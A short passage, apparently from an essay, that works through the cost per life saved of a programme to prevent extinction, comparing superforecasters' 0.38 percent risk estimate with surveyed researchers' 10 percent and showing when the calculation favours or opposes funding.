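The $1 billion example counts only people alive today. The disputed estimates of the risk aren't tiny either, since they run from the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to the surveyed researchers' 10 percent and beyond, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The programme's chance of preventing extinction is smaller, at one in 1,000 if the risk is 10 percent and about one in 26,000 if it is 0.38 percent. But governments pay for safety measures with odds like these when the cost per life saved is low enough. The calculation can also come out against paying. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million gets a cost of about $12 million per life, and should refuse to fund the programme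 even by the regulators' generous standard.
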